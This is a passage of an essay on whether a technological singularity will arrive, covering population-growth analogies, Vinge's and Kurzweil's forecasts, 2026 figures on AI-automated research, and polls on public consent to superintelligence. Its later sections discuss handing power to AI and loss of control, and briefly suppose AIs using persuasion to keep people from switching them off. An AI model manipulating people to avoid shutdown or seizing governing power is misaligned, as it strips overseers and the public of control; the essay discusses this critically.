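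The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is a little unfair, because von Foerster's paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the average family at just over two children, and it considers laws and heavy taxes as ways to bring families down to that size. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) also argues that von Foerster never believed the doomsday would arrive. Since von Foerster's paper, world fertility has fallen to a little over two children per woman, and outside China governments mostly did not have to force anyone to have fewer children.

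The physicist Victor Yakovenko has shown that the human population stopped growing hyperbolically around 2000. If a population is growing hyperbolically (the case *a* = 2), a graph of 1/*N* against time is a straight line that falls to zero on the singular date. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found such a line from about 1800 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030, but the data after 2000 depart from it. He now predicts that the population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. This forecast may also fail, since DeGeurin's figure is already higher than that, although Yakovenko used World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's.

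The population loop failed because, after a certain point, people stopped turning the extra wealth and knowledge that a larger population produced into larger families. An intelligence explosion could fail at a similar point, because it requires companies to keep turning better AI into more AI research. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do so, and copying software doesn't depend on people deciding to have children. But investors could run out of money, or governments could stop the companies.

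### Forecasts that are still open

Vernor Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 mostly on the steady improvement of hardware, and he knew that such forecasts had a poor record. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising the same thing would happen within thirty years. Vinge gave fixed dates so that his forecast could be proved wrong.

Vinge also thought that if a singularity was impossible, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. Processor clock speeds did stop rising much around 2005, but engineers put more processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing.

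Vinge (2010) kept to the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*, where he spoke of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard the singularity has not happened, since people still outperform AI at a good deal of intellectual work. Four years of his window remain, and the forecast looks much less eccentric than it did in 1993.

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029, the next date in his forecasts. He often cites his record to persuade people. He told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 were correct, and 78% correct to the year. Kurzweil made this count himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, and Luu notes that others often repeat it. An earlier count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, covered 108 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual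 Machines*. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, an online exercise, other people scored his predictions for 2009 much more harshly than he did.

| Who scored | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 94% (89 "entirely" and 13 "essentially" correct) | 6% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| Nine assessors | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |

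His predictions for 2019 did considerably worse than those for 2009 when 34 volunteers scored them.

Some of the gap comes from predictions worded so loosely that a friendly judge and a hostile one can honestly score them differently. But the two outside groups also disagreed with each other, so none of these percentages is very precise. The percentages also don't account for how hard the predictions were, and anyone could have said in 1999 that computers would get smaller. Kurzweil conceded to Fortune that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived a decade or more later than he predicted. A similar delay would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to around 2040. That matters a lot to a government deciding when to act, and to elderly transhumanists who may not live that long.

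### Whether progress has to slow down

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's curves and drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so an apparently exponential trend is the first half of an S-curve. Max More's "surges" are a similar idea. Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will level off.

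Modis is right that no trend continues for ever, but this does not show where the ceiling is. According to Fisher and Severini, he fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and rising. He had warned that the estimate was only notional, but internet use is an unusually favourable case for an S-curve because it cannot exceed 100%. The physical limit on machine capability may be so far above human level that it makes no difference this century.

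In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might occur one day, but thought 2045 was far too soon. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because people would also need software as capable as a mind, and to write it they would have to understand how the brain produces thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this research, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need, so each further step takes longer.

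Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be as complicated as they feared, because the genome that guides its growth holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. But a short set of instructions can produce a very intricate result, so the genome's size is weak evidence of how hard the brain is to understand. AI companies have mostly avoided the problem, because they can train a network without understanding in detail how it works. Complexity may still slow progress in another way, because making trained systems safe requires understanding them, which researchers also find difficult.

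Economists have measured something like a complexity brake. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that research productivity in the American economy halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Fisher and Severini cite the paper in arguing against the singularity.

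The chip figures support the case for an intelligence explosion once machines do the research, even though they look like strong evidence against one. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more research than the one before. Suppose AI became harder to improve at the same rate, and each doubling in its capability also doubled the amount of research it could do. The next doubling would need 1.14 times the work from twice the workforce, so it would take only 57% as long. That corresponds to *a* of about 1.8, well within the range for explosive growth. Progress in chips was only exponential because the number of human engineers could not double every two years.

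The calculation is generous in two ways. It assumes that AI research gets harder no faster than chip design did, but research in the economy as a whole has, and AI research may too. It also leaves out the computers that AI experiments need. A larger workforce sharing the same computers would spend much of its time waiting for them.

Robin Hanson instead reads economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In a 2000 paper, he modeled estimates of world output over two million years as a series of exponential growth modes. The economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Each new mode was about 60 to 250 times faster than the last. If another jump of that size came, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

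Hanson's next mode would feel like a singularity to anyone living through it, but growth within it would be steady and never become infinite. His evidence is thin, as he knew. Three modes give only two jumps, and nobody has reliable figures for the output of hunters 100,000 years ago. Yakovenko found that population growth shifted abruptly to a faster curve around 1700, at about the start of the Industrial Revolution, which gives some support to the idea of separate modes. A jump would also be very hard to see coming, because an economist in 1600 would have had centuries of data showing that the economy took many lifetimes to double.

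### Whether anyone can forecast this far ahead

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think the dispute depends less on technical knowledge than experts suppose. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as inevitable, and weak ones such as Nick Bostrom call it likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis make their own long-range forecasts using different curves, while strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts of technology can be useful. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

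Fisher and Severini argue that technical expertise cannot settle which curve the history of technology follows. They also distrust surveys of experts, which Bostrom used in 2014 instead of Kurzweil's curves. In the survey they examine, 31% of the people contacted replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the people conducting the survey had run. Respondents who had already absorbed the idea of a singularity might therefore have repeated it as if it were independent expert opinion.

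Their criticism of inevitability is convincing. Von Foerster's curve held for centuries and still broke within two generations. But they go too far in claiming that the debate's basic questions are not open to scientific proof. One of those questions is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible. Philosophers can dispute the word "intelligence" indefinitely, but researchers can find out what machines can do. Forecasts are also too unreliable to support the skeptics. Someone who could not have predicted in 2016 what AI would be like in 2026 has no better grounds for ruling out a singularity by 2036 than for promising one.

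### The evidence of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many practical problems. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample ("Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

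These results show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. They are weaker evidence against Acemoglu's narrower claim that a system that learns from people will not outdo them at tasks where nobody has good information about the right outcome. Mathematics is the opposite kind of task, since a computer can check a finished proof. AI research falls in between. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a line of research is worth two years' work.

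Evidence of a self-improvement loop has to come from AI research itself, because proving a theorem does not usually make the prover better at proving theorems. "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

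Doubling in seven months is very fast, but the speed of research would rise by less. If these tasks were typical of all research and agents did their share instantly, research would go 1.3 times as fast as it would without agents when they did 23% of the work, and 1.9 times as fast when they did 46%. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to do 90%. Automating the last few tasks brings the largest gains, so a company could see only modest gains for years and then very large ones within months. Real tasks also differ, and OpenAI's figure does not cover choosing what to investigate, which takes far longer than an afternoon.

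In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in what models can do more than additional computing power has. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. If Kaplan is right, a self-improvement loop could run largely in software, without waiting years for new chip factories, which would remove one of the main reasons for expecting a slow transition. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms. Without spare computers, even a million AI researchers could be unable to test their ideas.

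Algorithms can improve quickly without a self-sustaining loop. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. A steady sixfold gain is ordinary exponential growth, and AI companies achieved it while hiring more people and buying far more chips. In a self-sustaining loop, the yearly gain would rise, for instance from six times to ten and then to thirty, while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. The rise would also have to come from the machines' own work rather than a lucky discovery by people.

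Machines clearly help to build their successors, but nobody has yet shown that this help compounds. Whether it does cannot be determined from the published figures, because staff, spending and computing power have all been rising together. No company has shown an AI system running the whole cycle without people, from choosing a research question to training a better successor. In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which provides another date for checking the forecasts.

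A company could test for a loop more directly by giving two equally staffed teams the same computers, but giving one team its newest model and the other the previous year's. It could then compare how quickly each team improved the company's training methods. If the team with the newer model improved them faster, that alone would show only that the newer model was more useful. But if the company repeated the experiment with each generation, and the advantage kept growing even as the easy improvements ran out, it would have good evidence that *a* is greater than 1.

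## Who should decide, and what the public wants

If machines can keep improving themselves, someone has to decide whether to let them. Most transhumanists say that each person should make their own decisions about enhancement. That rule cannot settle whether to start a singularity, because nobody can opt out of one. In recent polls, most Americans oppose building superintelligence under current conditions.

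### The right to refuse

Anders Sandberg set out the liberal defence of enhancement in a 2001 essay on morphological freedom. He derived this freedom from people's right to their own bodies and described it as a negative right, meaning that others must not stop you from changing your body but don't have to help you.

A person who tries an experimental drug against ageing mostly risks their own life. If a company launches a superintelligence with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 415 million. The launch puts all 8.3 billion people at risk, and hardly any of them will have agreed to it.

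A ban would also override some people's wishes. Someone with a fatal disease could say that the ban denied them their only likely cure. But a negative right does not oblige other people to accept a risk for that patient's benefit. Libertarian transhumanists such as Max More should therefore find it especially hard to justify launching a superintelligence without consent. Technoprogressives believe people do have claims on one another's help, but they want democratic governments to weigh those claims.

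### Reasons for going ahead anyway

One possible reason for building superintelligence without everyone's consent is that most people would gain, perhaps more than a thousand years of life, by Bostrom's figures. But many of them would have refused the risk, unlike the heart patient in his comparison. Governments impose some risks without asking each person, such as the risk that an airliner will crash into a house. But that risk is tiny and voters can change the rules on flying, whereas the risk from superintelligence may be much larger and voters might be unable to change anything afterwards.

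Another argument is that people would agree if they understood what was on offer. Doctors reason this way about patients who are unconscious, but people can be asked what future they want. Torres thinks it highly dubious that most people would want a posthuman paradise once they had heard about it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of US adults, 72% of those who knew most about what AI could already do wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it was confirmed safe, compared with 49% of those who knew least. But people who worked in AI or called themselves experts were more open than average to unrestricted development. Nobody in the survey heard the full case for a posthuman future, but ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the opposition.

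Even if nobody could stop the technology, as people in AI companies sometimes say, that would not mean the public had consented to it, just as people who cannot prevent a burglary have not agreed to it. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should be able to agree to prohibit it. His argument works only if governments believe that nobody could control it, because a government that trusted its own engineers to do so might see a huge advantage in building it first.

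A vote would come closest to real consent, but it is hard to say who should take part. Even a unanimous American referendum would leave out about 96% of the world's people. A worldwide majority could still overrule billions. People accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they can try again at the next election, which might never come after a permanent transfer of power to machines. Requiring a very large majority would protect those who refuse, but it would let a minority block a cure for ageing that most people wanted.

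### What the polls measure

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes it as the first large public survey on the subject, to the institute's knowledge. The firm questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

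In one survey, 30% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Before answering, respondents read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics expected extreme risks.

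Campaigners often quote the total of 64%, but more than half of the people it includes would allow superhuman AI eventually. Some respondents may also have agreed with anything that sounded careful. About 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and at least as many supported regulating it like software. So more than a quarter must have supported both policies, which are hard to combine.

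Other pollsters have used different questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a later survey by Bryson Gillette, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses one by Blue Rose Research. The table also includes results from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025).

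| Pollster and date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, published February 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything |
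| Blue Rose Research, published November 2026 | Just over 2,000 US adults | 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI |

Wording makes a large difference to poll results. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The button question gave people no way to choose a slower pace, which may explain why so many said they would push it.

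Interest groups also pay for much of the polling on political issues. Jain (2026) warns in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that these groups often write biased questions and sometimes withhold results they dislike. The Future of Life Institute's questions mentioned both benefits and risks, but its survey would be more convincing if a pollster with no stake in the answer repeated it.

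The largest international surveys are mostly about AI in general. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41 to 45% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. People can enjoy a chatbot and still oppose superintelligence, so these surveys cannot show whether most of the world would consent to it.

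### Longer lives and better brains

Polls on superintelligence do not measure what people think of longer life or better health. In the 2025 survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason and 22% called it a bad one. Since 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, at least a fifth of respondents must have considered this transhumanist goal a good reason to build it but opposed building it for now.

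Pew Research Center's "AI and Human Enhancement" (2022) reported a survey of 10,260 US adults from November 2021. Seventy-eight percent would not want a brain chip that let them process information much faster and more accurately, and 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society. But 77% favoured using implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured using them to treat mental decline in old age. In a 2013 Pew survey of 2,012 adults, 56% said they would refuse treatments that let people live to at least 120, although 68% thought most other people would accept them.

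Radical enhancement is therefore unpopular too, at least in the United States. But morphological freedom does not depend on majority support, because the 20% who told Pew they would want the chip could have it without forcing it on anyone else.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signers would keep the prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would stay until the public also strongly supported development.

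The call to ban superintelligence has attracted an unusual mixture of people. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures. One signer explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not the temporary pause that an open letter had called for in 2023.

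The most common objections are practical. AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* raises the questions of who would enforce a ban and what would happen if some countries ignored it. The signers did not answer these questions or define how much public support would count as strong. If the threshold were two-thirds of adults, the 30% of Americans who said "never" could keep the ban in force indefinitely if a few percent more joined them.

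If Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest on a finished system, a ban on building one would also slow the research needed to meet the first condition for lifting it. Supporters can reply that scientists still have much to learn from weaker systems, which would stay legal. But people as different as Bannon and Wozniak can oppose the same technology while wanting different futures, so supporters might find it harder to agree on what to do if both conditions were met.

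### Self-rule and the risk of conflict

Consent at the start matters more if people cannot change their minds later. In "Handing over humanity" (November 2026), Teslo argues that they could not, even under the AI industry's hopeful plans. People would survive as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her concern that a permanent transfer of power would take choices away from later generations.

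Teslo's main example is Scott Alexander, who has described several kinds of handover to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In political philosophy, a "night-watchman state" only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so a "Night Watchman" AI would presumably leave most decisions to humans. In the "God" version, which Teslo thinks Alexander prefers, people who were satisfied that an AI was fully aligned would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Her objection applies much more strongly to "God" than to "Night Watchman".

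Teslo describes the Blue Rose results as a rejection of "AI gone right". In the poll, 59% rejected a world run by superintelligence, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 65% opposed a world without work. But some respondents may not have believed that such a world would go right. To distinguish them from people who would dislike even a benevolent machine government, a pollster would have to ask respondents to assume that the machines would govern as promised, and check that respondents had accepted that assumption.

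Voters already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers, as a defender of handover could point out, but parliaments can change those officials' powers. Dario Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover, though Williams thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that does not seem at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence.

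Torres thinks the transfer of power from humans to AIs could lead to war. In Torres's view, advocates of Plan A have not worked out how this transfer would happen when nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose it. Torres offers the possibility of war as a forecast, and advocates only debate and persuasion.

The evidence does not support "nearly all". In the 2025 survey, 16% of US adults, or roughly 40 million people, accepted the development of superhuman AI under present conditions, although they may not want it to govern them. Opposing something in a poll is also very different from fighting it. But a violent conflict would not need a majority. If one person in a thousand worldwide resisted by force, that would be more than eight million people. Governments might fight too, since a country that expected to live under its rivals' AI could attack their data centres first. Plan A,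 an agreement between two governments, would need to reassure all the others.

### Keeping a choice open

People could insist that any handover be reversible. The 86% who wanted an off switch seem to want something like this, and 59% of Americans told Pew that brain implants would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. But an off switch provides only part of what people need. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By their account, this takes four things:

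- People must be able to set goals and later change them.
- They need a working loop of observing the world, deciding what to do and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in their way.
- The people and machines that work for them must have sufficiently similar goals.

If AIs ran the farms, hospitals and power grids for 30 years and people stopped learning how to do that work, people could still switch the AIs off, but they would cut off their own food and electricity. To keep the handover reversible, people would have to go on training doctors and engineers even though the machines outperformed them, much as the US Navy teaches sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation fails. They would also need AIs that did not use their skill at persuasion to keep people from ever wanting to switch them off.

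The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then take its time to work out what future it wants. But at present death rates, about 620 million people would die during ten years of discussion. Deliberation can work on a smaller scale. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended a more liberal law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But Irish voters could reverse their decision later, and Ireland had a parliament and courts that nearly everyone accepted, while the world as a whole has no comparable institutions.

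An essay from Forethought argues that if people do hand over power, they should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their views. Its author fears that AIs might otherwise lock in the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, some of which are probably wrong. AIs that revise their views might avoid serious mistakes, but they would deliberate in people's place and could reach conclusions that hardly any human shared. Teslo would still object, and so would Pope Leo, who wants people to help choose the values that AI follows.

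Different communities could also choose different futures. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a framework in which people could form communities with very different rules and leave the ones they disliked. People in one city might merge with machines, while another city banned implants. This would restore much of morphological freedom, because people who refused enhancement would have somewhere to live as they wished.

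The Amish can live safely without much modern technology because American police and courts protect them. Unenhanced communities would need similar protection from posthuman neighbours, and probably only a superintelligence could provide it. Each community could then choose how to live, but whoever built the superintelligence would already have decided for all of them that it should exist.
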